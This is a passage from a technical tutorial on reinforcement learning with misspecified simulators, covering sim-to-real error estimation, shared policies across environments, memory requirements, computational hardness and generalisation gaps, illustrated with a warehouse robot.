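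One can also compare the two runs at the same time step instead of in the same state. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the reward difference at a given step into a response error, where the simulator has the right state but the wrong reward, and a state-displacement error, where earlier mistakes have led to the wrong mix of states. This split helps locate faults. If simulated deliveries start to go wrong at step 500, the cause may be a friction error at step 20, in which case tuning the simulator at step 500 won't correct it.

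### Estimating the difference from logs

In practice nobody has the true transition probabilities. Engineers have logs from the real machine, perhaps a few thousand transitions, each recording a state, an action and the next state. They use these logs mainly in three ways.

**Fitting the simulator's parameters.** System identification means adjusting quantities such as friction, mass and delay until the simulator reproduces the logs. A common criterion is maximum likelihood, which selects the settings under which the logged transitions are most probable. The fitted values can also show engineers what to correct. If the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.6 and the fitted value is 0.4, they know that the friction is set too high and what to change it to.

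The method can only correct faults that the simulator has a parameter for, and it may hide the others. Suppose the true friction is 0.4 and the brakes respond 50 milliseconds late, but the simulator has no delay. From 1 metre per second, the real robot stops in 17.7 centimetres, 5 of which are due to the delay. Fitting friction alone gives a value of 0.29. The simulator now reproduces every logged stop, but from 2 metres per second it predicts a stopping distance of 71 centimetres, when the real distance is 61. A few logged stops at the higher speed would reveal the problem, because no single friction value fits both speeds.

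Some parameters cannot be estimated separately. For example, logs that contain only accelerations on level ground determine the ratio of motor force to mass, but neither quantity alone. Pooling logs from many floors also tends to produce a single intermediate friction value, which may not be accurate for any of those floors.

When no setting reproduces reality exactly, maximum likelihood weights errors by how often each state appears in the log. Dann and colleagues argue that this can reduce accuracy on the few transitions that determine a policy's value while fitting common but irrelevant ones better. A robot's log mostly records driving along aisles, so a fit to it will favour accuracy in the aisles over accuracy at the ledge.

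**Comparing one-step predictions.** The engineers set the simulator to a logged state, apply the logged action and measure how far the predicted next state is from the recorded one. Because every prediction starts from a real state, errors do not build up from step to step, and the engineers can map them by location, speed or load. The simulator must be able to start from any logged state, which is hard if part of that state, such as wheel wear, was never recorded.

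Randomness makes a simulator's errors harder to interpret. If real floors jolt the robot by a centimetre or so at each step, even a perfect simulator will show errors of about that size. The engineers need to repeat the same action to learn how much error to expect from chance.

The average error can also be low even when the simulator is badly wrong about the transitions that matter most. In the ledge example, a robot slides off in about one of every 18,000 transitions. A log of 10,000 transitions more likely than not contains no slides, and a single slide would barely change the average.

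The exact formula suggests measuring the error in value instead of position. Modhe and colleagues train simulators with a loss that does this, comparing the value of the real next state in each logged transition with the average value of the simulated ones. A 2-centimetre error at the ledge then adds a great deal to the loss, while a 10-centimetre error in an open aisle adds almost nothing. But values are specific to a policy, so they become outdated as the policy improves. Earlier value-aware methods had done poorly on continuous control tasks. By refitting the value estimates while the simulator was still training, Modhe and colleagues roughly matched the standard method on most of their simulated tasks and beat it on some, which is modest support for value-aware training. Outdated values aren't a problem when the measure is used to check a finished policy, because the policy no longer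 changes. The measure still can't make up for transitions that are missing from the log.

**Training a classifier.** In a classifier two-sample test, engineers label each transition as simulated or from the warehouse and train a classifier to tell the two apart. They then score it on transitions it has not seen, usually by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen warehouse transition as more warehouse-like than a randomly chosen simulated one. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. The test needs no list of parameters and can detect differences that nobody thought to look for.

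A classifier trained to tell simulated data from real data may pick up differences that have nothing to do with the simulator's physics. If the simulated robot usually drives at 2 metres per second and the real one at 1, the classifier can separate the two sets by speed alone. *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) derives a transition classifier, but has to assume that both sets contain the same states and actions equally often.

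A second classifier removes the need for this assumption. *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (2026), which studies when to hold buses at stops, trains one classifier on the state, action and outcome and another on only the state and action. With equal numbers of real and simulated examples, the first classifier's log-odds estimate how much more common the whole transition is in the real data, and the second's estimate how much more common the state and action are. Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of the logarithm of P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a). If a certain skid is six times as common in the warehouse log as in the simulated data, and the speed and steering that led to it are three times as common, then the skid is twice as likely in the warehouse as in the simulator at that speed and steering.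 The result describes the system that produced the log, which may not be the one where the policy is used. The bus study used a different system for its final evaluation, and a warehouse log would also be out of date if someone resurfaced the floor after the logging ended.

The way the data is split can also ruin the test. Neighbouring transitions in a run are nearly identical, so the bus study holds out whole trajectories instead of random rows. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) reports a different failure from comparing two simulator configurations row by row. The two were identical to the last bit, yet the classifier scored an AUC of 0.29 on held-out data. It had memorised the label of each training row, so it mislabelled the row's twin when the twin appeared in the held-out set with the opposite label. A one-sided test,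 which checks only for scores above 0.5, finds no difference here, but a two-sided test wrongly finds overwhelming evidence of one. When rows come in matched pairs, it is better to test the differences within pairs. In the same study, tests of this kind detected every planted fault.

Even a valid classifier test doesn't show whether a difference matters. Blue walls give an AUC of 1, but the ledge leaves it close to 0.5 because it appears in few transitions and changes the outcome of even fewer. Given enough data, a good classifier will distinguish any simulator from reality, so a high score is a weak reason to reject one. Engineers could weight the estimated ratios by the value of each outcome, as the exact formula requires. They can also use the classifier to improve the simulator. *Mismatched No More* (2021) trains a learned simulator to fool the classifier while training the policy to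 earn high returns on transitions that look real.

### Looking for the policy that exposes the simulator

All three methods rely on logs, which reflect where an earlier policy went. Suppose steps beside the ledge make up 0.1% of the log but 5% of a new policy's time. The simulator's errors there count 50 times as heavily for the new policy as in the log's average. Dann and colleagues call the largest such ratio, over all policies of interest, the coverage constant (their definition also includes the length of the task). Their bound on the change in value multiplies the logged error by this constant. If one of these policies visits states that are missing from the log, the constant is infinite and there is no bound.

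Optimisation makes this worse, because a training algorithm searches for high simulated returns and can get them by exploiting simulator errors that favour the robot. If a simulated robot can take a corner at full speed because the tyre model overestimates grip, training will tend to produce a policy that takes corners at full speed.

Dann and colleagues therefore propose to choose the simulator that minimises the largest difference in value over all policies of interest:

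minimise over simulators the maximum over policies π of | V_W(π) − V_S(π) |

Searching over every policy directly is impractical, so they replace the search with a reinforcement learning problem they call the Error-MDP. It has the transitions of the real environment, but the reward at each step is the simulator's one-step prediction error, measured by how far the predicted distribution would have to be moved to match the real one. A policy earns a high return in this problem by repeatedly reaching situations that the simulator predicts poorly. If values change smoothly from state to state, the simulator's error in estimating any policy's value is at most the highest achievable return in the Error-MDP times a constant that depends on how smooth the values are.

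Their algorithm repeatedly trains a critic to estimate where the simulator's predictions fail, collects more real transitions from those places, and refits the simulator. In a small demonstration, an agent had to cross a room through a gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it downward. Data from random actions rarely covered the gap. The critic identified the windy region, the algorithm sampled it heavily in the next rounds, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

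The experiments covered five control tasks and started from data that under-represented the difficult regions, such as foot contacts and joint limits. Compared with maximum likelihood, the method reduced the error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. The average error also fell in four tasks. In the fifth, a pendulum, it rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while the error in the difficult region fell from 0.178 to 0.081, so choosing by average error would have meant picking the worse simulator for training a controller. However, the maximum-likelihood baseline saw only the initial biased data, while the new method could request more, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

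A second experiment gave both methods a million steps in the target environment. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside each learned simulator and ran them in the target. Policies trained in the policy-aware simulator came close to the best achievable return on all four tasks. The baseline method collected data by pursuing reward and fitted its simulator by maximum likelihood, and policies trained in that simulator failed on three of the tasks. This result is the more persuasive one because it tests how well the simulators work for training policies, but it does not separate the effect of the new objective from the effect of the new way of collecting data.

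The "real" environments in these experiments were also simulations, so crashes did no damage. At ten decisions a second, a million steps would take a physical robot about 28 hours of continuous driving. The robot would spend much of that time in the places where the simulator is least accurate, which in the warehouse include the edge of the loading dock. Engineers would need to install a barrier there or use a cheap robot before letting the algorithm choose where to drive.

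## Finding out whether one policy can do well in every environment

Measuring how much two environments differ does not show whether one policy can do well in both. Environments with little in common may share a good policy, as the grey-walled simulator and the blue-walled warehouse did for a robot that ignores colour, and nearly identical environments may require opposite actions.

Suppose two halls differ only in which side of the aisle forklifts use. At each step, a robot on the forklifts' side has a 0.1% chance of a collision that ends the delivery, and a robot on the other side has none. The distance between the halls is only 0.001. But over a delivery of 1,800 steps, a robot that keeps to the safe side always arrives, while one that keeps to the forklifts' side arrives 17% of the time, so the best policy for one hall does very badly in the other. The simulation lemma rules out such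 a reversal only if the one-step difference is much smaller than one divided by the number of steps, and here it is nearly twice that value.

An agent with a single policy can cope with contexts like these either by taking actions that are good enough in all the contexts it can't tell apart, or by finding out which context it is in and acting accordingly.

### What memory is worth

An example with three actions shows when each approach is better. An agent faces one of two equally likely contexts, and its initial observations don't reveal which one. Action A gives a reward of 1 per step in the first context and 0 in the second, and action B does the reverse. Action C gives 0.95 per step in both.

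The best memoryless policy always plays C, which returns 0.95H over H steps, while any mixture of A and B averages 0.5 per step. A memory-based policy can try A once, observe the reward, and from then on play whichever action gives a reward of 1. Its expected return is 0.5 + (H − 1) = H − 0.5, which exceeds 0.95H only if H is greater than 10. Compared with always playing C, trying A first lowers the expected return from 4.75 to 4.5 over 5 steps, but raises it from 95 to 99.5 over 100 steps.

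The break-even point depends on how good the compromise is. If C gives a reward of c per step, then beyond 0.5/(1 − c) steps an agent with memory earns more than one that always chooses C. That is 50 steps at c = 0.99 and fewer than two at c = 0.7. The break-even point also depends on the objective. An agent that always tries A first earns only H − 1 in the second context, so if agents are judged by their worst context, it needs more than 20 steps to beat C at c = 0.95. Choosing the first action by coin toss brings the expected total back to H − 0.5 in both contexts.

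The calculation assumes that the agent can observe the reward for its action. Many deployed agents can't and have to rely on other evidence, as the warehouse robot does with wheel slip. If the required return is only 0.9H, C is adequate in both contexts, so the agent doesn't need memory, however long the task is.

C is not the best action in either context, so an agent trained in only one context would learn not to use it. If engineers trained a separate agent for each context and let the agents vote, the vote would be between A and B. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best memoryless policy for a family of MDPs can consist entirely of actions that are suboptimal in every member.

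Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly every context and still be a bad choice. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step in 99% of contexts and −150 in the other 1%, while doing nothing gives 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of contexts, but its average reward is −0.51 per step. Taking it at random half the time would halve that loss. Always taking the action may well count as adequate under a standard that lets a policy fall short in 2% of contexts, because that standard doesn't limit how far the policy falls short. Where losses can be this large, the standard should also limit their size.

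### When no single action will do

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) works out when an agent must use memory. It considers a state that every near-optimal policy is likely to pass through, such as a junction. One action may be enough there if it is nearly optimal in both contexts, as C is in the example. But if the good actions in one context are all bad in the other, the agent needs memory to choose between them.

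Their argument is short. The agent chooses its action from its current memory and its goal. If its memory at the junction has the same distribution in both contexts, so do its actions, and in at least one context it takes a wrong action at least half the time. Let g be the least by which a right action beats a wrong one there, ρ the least probability that a near-optimal policy reaches the junction, and T the latest step at which it does so. Then any policy whose value is within

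½ · ρ · γᵀ · g

of the best possible in both contexts must arrive at the junction with different memories. If it is certain to arrive at step 10, with γ = 0.99 and g = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.23. It follows that if nothing before the junction distinguishes the contexts, no fixed policy can come that close to the best in both, however much it remembers.

Yamin and colleagues tested this in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. In one context the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent knows which end it should reach but not which context it is in. A memoryless agent reached the correct end in 19% of trials. An agent that saw its last three steps and actions succeeded in 88%, and two recurrent agents succeeded in 75% and 78%. A memoryless agent that was told the context succeeded in 100%.

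These figures reflect both missing information and difficulty in training. An agent that committed to one arm of the fork would succeed half the time, so most of the memoryless agent's shortfall below 50% is a failure of training. The same observation called for opposite actions in different episodes, and the agent often dithered at the fork. A recurrent agent that was told the context also scored only 78%, so the other recurrent agents may have fallen short because they were hard to train rather than because they lacked information.

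For a second, more direct measurement, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the context from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance for any of the agents that had not been told the context, since the corridor gives no clue. Once the agents had tried an arm and returned, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for those with memory and 50% of the time for the one without.

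A wrong turn in ForkWorld adds a few steps, but in the forklift halls the robot's first evidence of which hall it is in is a collision, so remembering past observations is useless. Choosing a side at random helps a little, and how much depends on how often the robot chooses. If it picks a side at random at every step, it arrives 41% of the time in either hall. If it picks once and stays on that side, it arrives 58% of the time, because half of its runs are completely safe. Staying on one side requires the robot to remember its choice, even though it learns nothing about the hall. A sensor that detected forklifts from a distance would help far more.

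### Uncertainty left by limited training

So far the context has been hidden because the agent had no sensor for it. Limited training also hides it, as the clothing experiment showed. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent sees only part of the state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

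The construction starts with a prior probability for each MDP that could be the true one. The training data D update these to a posterior distribution, P(M | D). Each episode of the epistemic POMDP then draws one MDP from the posterior and keeps it until the episode ends. The agent sees the ordinary state s, but not which MDP was drawn. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return in the new environment equals its value in this artificial problem:

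expected test return of π = average of V(π, M), with M drawn from P(M | D)

So the policy with the highest value there is the best one to deploy given what is known from training. That policy generally needs memory, and if memory isn't allowed, the best policy may need to be random. Ordinary algorithms that treat the training environments as one fully observed MDP don't encourage the policy to use either memory or randomness.

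Suppose a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.6 and a coat with probability 0.4, and the agent keeps guessing until it is right. A deterministic memoryless policy guesses "shirt" every time. It is right on the first guess in 60% of cases, but repeats the same wrong guess forever in the other 40%.

A random memoryless policy that guesses "shirt" with probability q needs 0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q) guesses on average. This average is lowest when the policy guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability, which gives q = 0.55 and 1.98 guesses. Guessing "shirt" 60% of the time, to match its probability, takes 2 guesses, the same as flipping a fair coin.

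A policy with memory guesses "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat", so it needs 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 guesses on average. Ghosh and colleagues ended episodes after 20 guesses. Under that limit, the deterministic policy would make an average of 8 wrong guesses, compared with 0.4 for the policy with memory.

Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is a poor substitute. In a maze, an agent should act decisively in places that resemble its training and explore at random where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues prove that standard methods for encouraging randomness can do arbitrarily badly because they don't account for what the agent is uncertain about.

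In 2021 they built an algorithm called LEEP on this idea. It trained four policies, each on a different random resampling of the training levels, and penalised each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy took the highest probability that any of the four gave each action, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. An action therefore kept a substantial probability even if only one policy gave it a high one.

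With 200 training levels per game, LEEP earned higher returns on new levels than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in three of four Procgen games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below the untrained policy's, while LEEP's did not. Four policies trained without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, so the gain did not come just from training several policies. The policies in LEEP's theory are memoryless, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of memory.

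Ghosh and colleagues themselves called LEEP a crude approximation that might be hard to scale. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* has since applied the epistemic POMDP formulation to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed log and can't collect more data. That paper also distinguishes the formulation from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt to new ones. Meta-reinforcement learning involves many actual MDPs, whereas an epistemic POMDP assumes a single true MDP that the agent has not fully identified.

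### How hard it is to compute the best shared policy

Suppose instead that the engineers know the transition probabilities of every context. Researchers call the problem a latent MDP if each episode draws its context from a known distribution and the goal is to maximize average return. A multi-environment MDP has a finite set of contexts without probabilities, and the goal is usually to maximize return in the worst context. Both problems can be infeasible to solve exactly.

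Two contexts are enough to cause trouble, even for the average. Imagine a robot that passes a row of shelves looking for a spare bin and has time to check only one side of each. In the first hall, checking the left side of shelf i finds a bin except with probability 1/aᵢ, where aᵢ is a whole number, and the right side is always empty. In the second hall the sides are swapped. If L is the product of the numbers for the shelves where the robot checks left, and R the product for the others, its average success rate over the two halls is

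1 − ½ (1/L + 1/R)

Because L times R is the same for every policy, the success rate is highest when L and R are equal. With four shelves numbered 2, 3, 4 and 6, the robot should check left at 2 and 6 and right at 3 and 4. The products L and R are then both 12, and the success rate is 91.7%. If the robot instead checks one side at 2 and 3 and the other side at 4 and 6, the success rate is 89.6%.

For a long row, finding the best policy therefore includes the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal products. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. So finding the best memoryless policy for two known MDPs is also NP-hard. Memory doesn't help, because a robot that is still searching has seen only empty shelves.

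In general, the worst-case objective is even harder. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) study tasks of fixed length with any finite number of environments. Earlier work had shown that the problem is PSPACE-complete for policies that may use their whole history, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of computer memory. For policies that use only the current observation and the time, Bovy and colleagues prove that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The difficulty arises because a memoryless policy has to randomize independently at every step, so it can't coordinate its choices the way the robot that picks one side of the aisle does.

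They also prove that for n environments, some best worst-case policy makes one random draw at the start from at most n deterministic policies, which may use memory. This simplifies the search, since with two halls, engineers never need to combine more than two deterministic policies.

Other questions about the same models are easier. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a policy can get as close as desired to certain success in every environment. An algorithm can answer this in polynomial time if the number of environments is fixed, whereas the same question is undecidable for general POMDPs. So for a few known contexts, it can be easier to find out whether near-certain success is possible than to find the best policy when it isn't.

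The number of memory states a shared policy needs can also grow quickly with the number of environments. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) constructs families of 2n environments in which every successful policy needs at least 2ⁿ memory states, because it must record exactly which environments it has ruled out. Storing 2ⁿ states takes only n bits, so 20 environments would require only 10 bits. In tasks without a time limit, any finite amount of memory may be too little. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a case with two environments in which a policy with unlimited memory does better in both than any policy with finite memory.

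More memory can also hurt performance in new environments if the known environments are only a sample. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, warn that policies with unlimited memory do best on the sampled environments but overfit to them, which hurts their performance on new ones. For example, a robot that learned to recognise five training floors by their exact patterns of wheel slip might act poorly on a sixth.

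In practice, engineers sometimes simplify the problem by finding the range of each transition probability across the environments and planning as if every transition could take its worst value at once. Rickard and colleagues point out that this makes the policy too cautious. For example, wind may push a drone left or right into an obstacle, but it is unlikely to do both on the same flight. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) keeps each environment's transition probabilities together, limits the policy's memory, and optimises the policy for whichever environment is currently worst for it. In one of its examples, an obstacle may be in any of three places, and a policy that is optimal for one place fails to solve the task in all three. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) looks for the policy with the best average performance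 across environments among deterministic memoryless policies, which are easier to compute, analyse and deploy.

### When similar environments are still hard to learn from

Learning adds another obstacle, because the agent has to discover the transition probabilities and rewards by trial and error. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) ask what the environments must have in common for an agent to learn a shared policy in a reasonable number of trials. They consider tasks of H steps with a total reward of at most 1.

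Their first condition, Weak Proximity, requires that rewards and transition probabilities differ by no more than stated amounts between any two environments, and that a single policy be optimal, or within α of optimal, from the starting state in every environment. Malik and colleagues give the example of a robot that completes its task by reaching any of several goals. One goal is the same in every task and the others vary, so a policy that heads for the shared goal is always optimal.

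If the differences are much smaller than 1/H, learning is easy, because a policy trained in one environment will do almost as well in the rest. Malik and colleagues prove that it can become intractable once the differences are of the order of 1/H. In their construction the transitions are deterministic and identical, only the rewards vary slightly, and one policy is perfectly optimal from the start in every environment. The learner can solve each environment separately with little effort and can query any state it likes. Even so, to have an even chance of finding a policy within 0.25 of the best simple one on average, it needs a number of queries of the order of

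min( |A|ᴴ, 2ᵈ )

where |A| is the number of actions and d the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is about 10¹⁵. The environments are trees with |A|ᴴ possible paths, and the small differences in reward leave enough room to hide the shared path, so that the learner has to try essentially all of them. The same bound holds if the rewards are identical and the transition probabilities vary slightly.

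Strong Proximity requires the shared policy to be near-optimal from every state, including states it would never reach. Suppose an agent starts at a junction. A right turn leads to an aisle where the same next action earns 1 in both contexts. After a left turn, the action that earns 1 in one context earns 0 in the other. Turning right is optimal from the start in both contexts, as Weak Proximity requires. But no single memoryless policy is near-optimal from the left-hand aisle in both contexts, so Strong Proximity fails.

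Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that works under Strong Proximity if all environments share the same deterministic transitions. It builds the policy one step at a time. At each step it samples some environments and, for every action, estimates the immediate reward plus the best value obtainable afterwards in each one. It then keeps the action with the highest average estimate. The estimates assume each environment's own specialist takes over after the action. In the junction example, both turns would score 1, so the algorithm might turn left, after which the shared policy can average only 0.5. Strong Proximity rules out this error because it ensures the shared policy can do nearly as well as the specialists from any state the action leads to.

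The rewards may then differ by any amount, so similar rewards are unnecessary as well as insufficient. The number of sampled environments required is polynomial but large. For 20 steps, four actions, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 323,000 at each step. The guarantee also weakens by 3αH, so even if a shared policy is within 0.001 of optimal everywhere, the loss could still reach 0.3 over 100 steps.

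Malik and colleagues call their positive result preliminary and its setting a toy one. In a real warehouse, transitions are not deterministic, and nobody can check that a policy is near-optimal from every state. The result is more useful as a warning that training may fail to find a policy that does well in every environment, even when one exists.

### Comparing specialists with a shared policy

Engineers can test for a shared policy in any simulator that lets them set the context. They choose a handful of contexts that include the extremes, train a specialist policy in each, and run every specialist in all the other contexts. If one specialist meets the required return in every context, as when a policy trained on slick floors also does well enough on dry ones, it can serve as the shared policy. Otherwise, they train a new policy on all the contexts and compare its return in each context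 with that of the specialist trained there.

Three versions of the shared policy are worth training: one without memory, one with memory, and one that is told the context. The third may be impossible to deploy, but its results help explain why the others fall short. The table gives invented success rates for the warehouse robot, with a required return of 95%.

| Context | Specialist | Shared, told the context | Shared, with memory | Shared, memoryless | Likely explanation |
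|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% | A memoryless policy is enough |
| Damp aisle | 98% | 98% | 97% | 89% | The robot needs memory |
| Wet edge of the loading dock | 97% | 96% | 85% | 80% | The robot discovers the poor grip too late and needs a sensor |
| Wet floor, heavy load | 97% | 90% | 89% | 86% | The shared policy was badly trained |
| Oily floor | 80% | 79% | 76% | 70% | Probably no policy reaches 95% |

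In the fourth row, a policy that is told the context could in principle copy each specialist exactly, so its shortfall must come from training. The policy may have had too few training steps or too small a network, or learning in one context may have disrupted what it learned in another. The shared policy should get as many training steps in each context as the specialist did, or the comparison will favour the specialists.

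ForkWorld illustrates another possible explanation for the third row. A recurrent policy may be so hard to train that it does badly even with the right information. Yamin and colleagues checked for this by training a recurrent agent with the context as an input. If the warehouse robot's memory-based policy also stays near 85% when its input includes whether the dock is wet, a new sensor won't fix the problem.

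ForkWorld's average scores for each goal and context are close to multiples of one eighth, which suggests that each of the eight training runs either solved a case or failed it completely. Engineers who train each policy only once could easily mistake an unlucky run for evidence that no single policy does well in every environment. They also need enough test deliveries. At success rates near 95%, the difference between two policies over 400 deliveries each has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a gap of two points may be chance. With 4,000 deliveries each, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points.

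Another approach is to measure how closely one policy can imitate the specialists. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a memoryless shared policy's average return is at least the specialists' average minus a penalty for the differences between their action probabilities and its own. The penalty contains the factor √2/(1 − γ)², which is about 14,000 at γ = 0.99. With rewards of at most 1 per step, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 5 out of 100 would require almost perfect imitation. A shared policy can also do well without imitating the specialists closely. In the three-action example, the specialists play A and B, which no single memoryless policy can imitate, yet playing C earns 95% of their return. Comparing returns would reveal this, provided the shared policy was trained to maximize return and not to copy the specialists.

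A specialist's score may underestimate the best achievable return, since its training may have failed too. A shared policy sometimes beats a specialist, for instance by learning to steer on an easy floor before training on a hard one. If every specialist achieves the required return but the shared policy doesn't, there may still be a better shared policy that training did not find. If the shared policy achieves the required return in every context tested, one policy is enough for those contexts, but possibly not for contexts left out of the test.

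## Choosing how many training environments to use, and how varied

A policy that does well in every training context may have learned something that applies to the whole family of contexts, or it may have memorised the ones it was trained on. Its training returns look the same either way. Measuring the generalisation gap with held-out contexts helps to tell which happened.

### How the gap shrinks with more training environments

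Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, write this gap as a formula. Training uses n contexts c₁, …, cₙ drawn from some distribution, and the gap for policy π is

(1/n) Σ V(π, cᵢ) − E[ V(π, c) ], with c drawn from the same distribution.

Engineers can estimate the second term from the held-out contexts. They have to hold out whole contexts, not just episodes, because new deliveries on a floor where the robot trained don't show how it performs on other floors. The rarer the failure they want to detect, the more contexts they need to hold out.

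For a policy fixed in advance, the expected gap between its average success rate on the n training contexts and its true average is zero. Training creates a gap by selecting, from many candidates, one that happens to suit those contexts. Suppose there are N candidates, each with some success rate in every context. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance that a given candidate's average over n contexts exceeds its true average by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). The chance that this happens for at least one candidate is at most N exp(−2nε²). So with 95% confidence, the gap is at most √(ln(20N) / (2n)). For a million candidates, that is 20.5 percentage points with 200 training contexts and 2.9 with 10,000. A neural network can represent so many policies that the bound is too loose to be useful in practice, but in experiments the gap does shrink with more contexts,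 at a rate that depends on the network.

The classic measurement is in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). The paper introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin, and a program generates each level from a random seed. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, either on a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply. The table shows the percentage of levels that each of two networks solved.

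| Training levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

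The larger network needed 4,000 levels to bring the gap below two points, and the smaller one needed 16,000. With only 2,000 levels, the larger network did slightly better on new levels than the smaller one did with an unlimited supply, so a better network can make up for a shortage of environments. The smaller network's gap closed partly because its score on the training levels fell by ten points.

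The number of levels needed depends on the task. In randomly generated mazes, the same researchers still found a gap of almost 12 points at 16,000 levels, and the gap fell below one point only at 64,000. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, the return on the training levels also rose once the set was large enough, which they attribute to the mix of easy and hard levels acting as a curriculum.

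They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as many older benchmarks in effect do. The agents got through the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. Shuffling the levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

A generalization gap is hard to interpret without knowing what an untrained agent would score. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compares trained agents with a policy that picks actions at random, run on the same levels. In the game Heist, the trained agents had an average return of 2.88 on new levels and the random policy 3.15, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer training raised the agents' return on the training levels to 6.94, where the random policy scored 3.54, but did not improve their return on new levels.

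Keshari also found that test results can depend on how the tester chooses actions from the trained network's probabilities. In the game Miner, sampling actions from these probabilities gave a return of 5.93 on new levels, about five times the random policy's. Always taking the most probable action gave 0.60, about half the random policy's. In Fruitbot, taking the most probable action worked better. These agents trained for only 8 million steps, so fully trained ones may be less sensitive to this choice. Of the eleven published codebases in the study that test on new levels, nine do not explicitly set the rule for choosing actions where they run the test, so their users may not know which policy they are measuring.

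Some learners need fewer environments than others. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared agents that plan with a baseline that does not, and found that the baseline caught up only when every training episode brought a new task. Simulators can supply that many tasks, but a physical warehouse can't. More data from the same environment does not substitute for more environments, and *RLVE* (2025) also reports this for language models. However, *EnvFactory* (2026) suggests that the benefit of adding environments tails off.

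### When the frequencies are wrong

Testing a policy on held-out contexts from the simulator shows how well it does when contexts occur as often as they do in the simulator. If the warehouse has the same contexts in different proportions, a simple rule limits how much worse the policy can do there.

Write p(c) for the frequency of context c in training, q(c) for its frequency in deployment, and L(c) for the policy's expected loss there, which must not be negative. Suppose no context is more than C times as common in deployment as in training, so that q(c) ≤ C · p(c) for every c. Multiplying both sides by L(c) and adding up over the contexts gives

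Σ q(c) L(c) ≤ C · Σ p(c) L(c)

The left-hand side is the expected loss in deployment, and the sum on the right is the expected loss at the training frequencies. Moving from training to deployment can therefore increase the expected loss by at most a factor of C.

Suppose wet floors make up 10% of simulated deliveries and 40% of real ones. Dry floors fall from 90% to 60%, so wet floors have the largest ratio of real to simulated frequency, and C = 4. A failure rate of 1% in the simulator can therefore become at most 4% in the warehouse. It reaches 4% if every failure happens on a wet floor, because the robot then fails on 10% of wet-floor deliveries, and these make up 40% of real deliveries. If the robot fails equally often on both kinds of floor, the rate stays at 1%, and if it fails only on dry floors, the rate falls to 0.67%. Engineers who record failures separately for each kind of floor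 don't need the bound, because they can calculate the new rate directly.

The rule also applies to violation risk if the loss is set to 1 in each context where the policy falls below the required return and 0 elsewhere. Guaranteeing a violation risk of at most 2% in this warehouse requires a violation risk of at most 0.5% in the simulator.

A context that never occurs in training has no such bound, because no finite C satisfies the condition. If the simulator has no oily floors and they make up 3% of real deliveries, the robot may fail on all of them. This could raise the failure rate by up to three percentage points, but if the loss is the cost of the damage, the increase has no obvious limit. A context in the training distribution can also be missing from the sample. One with a frequency of 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing among 1,000 draws.

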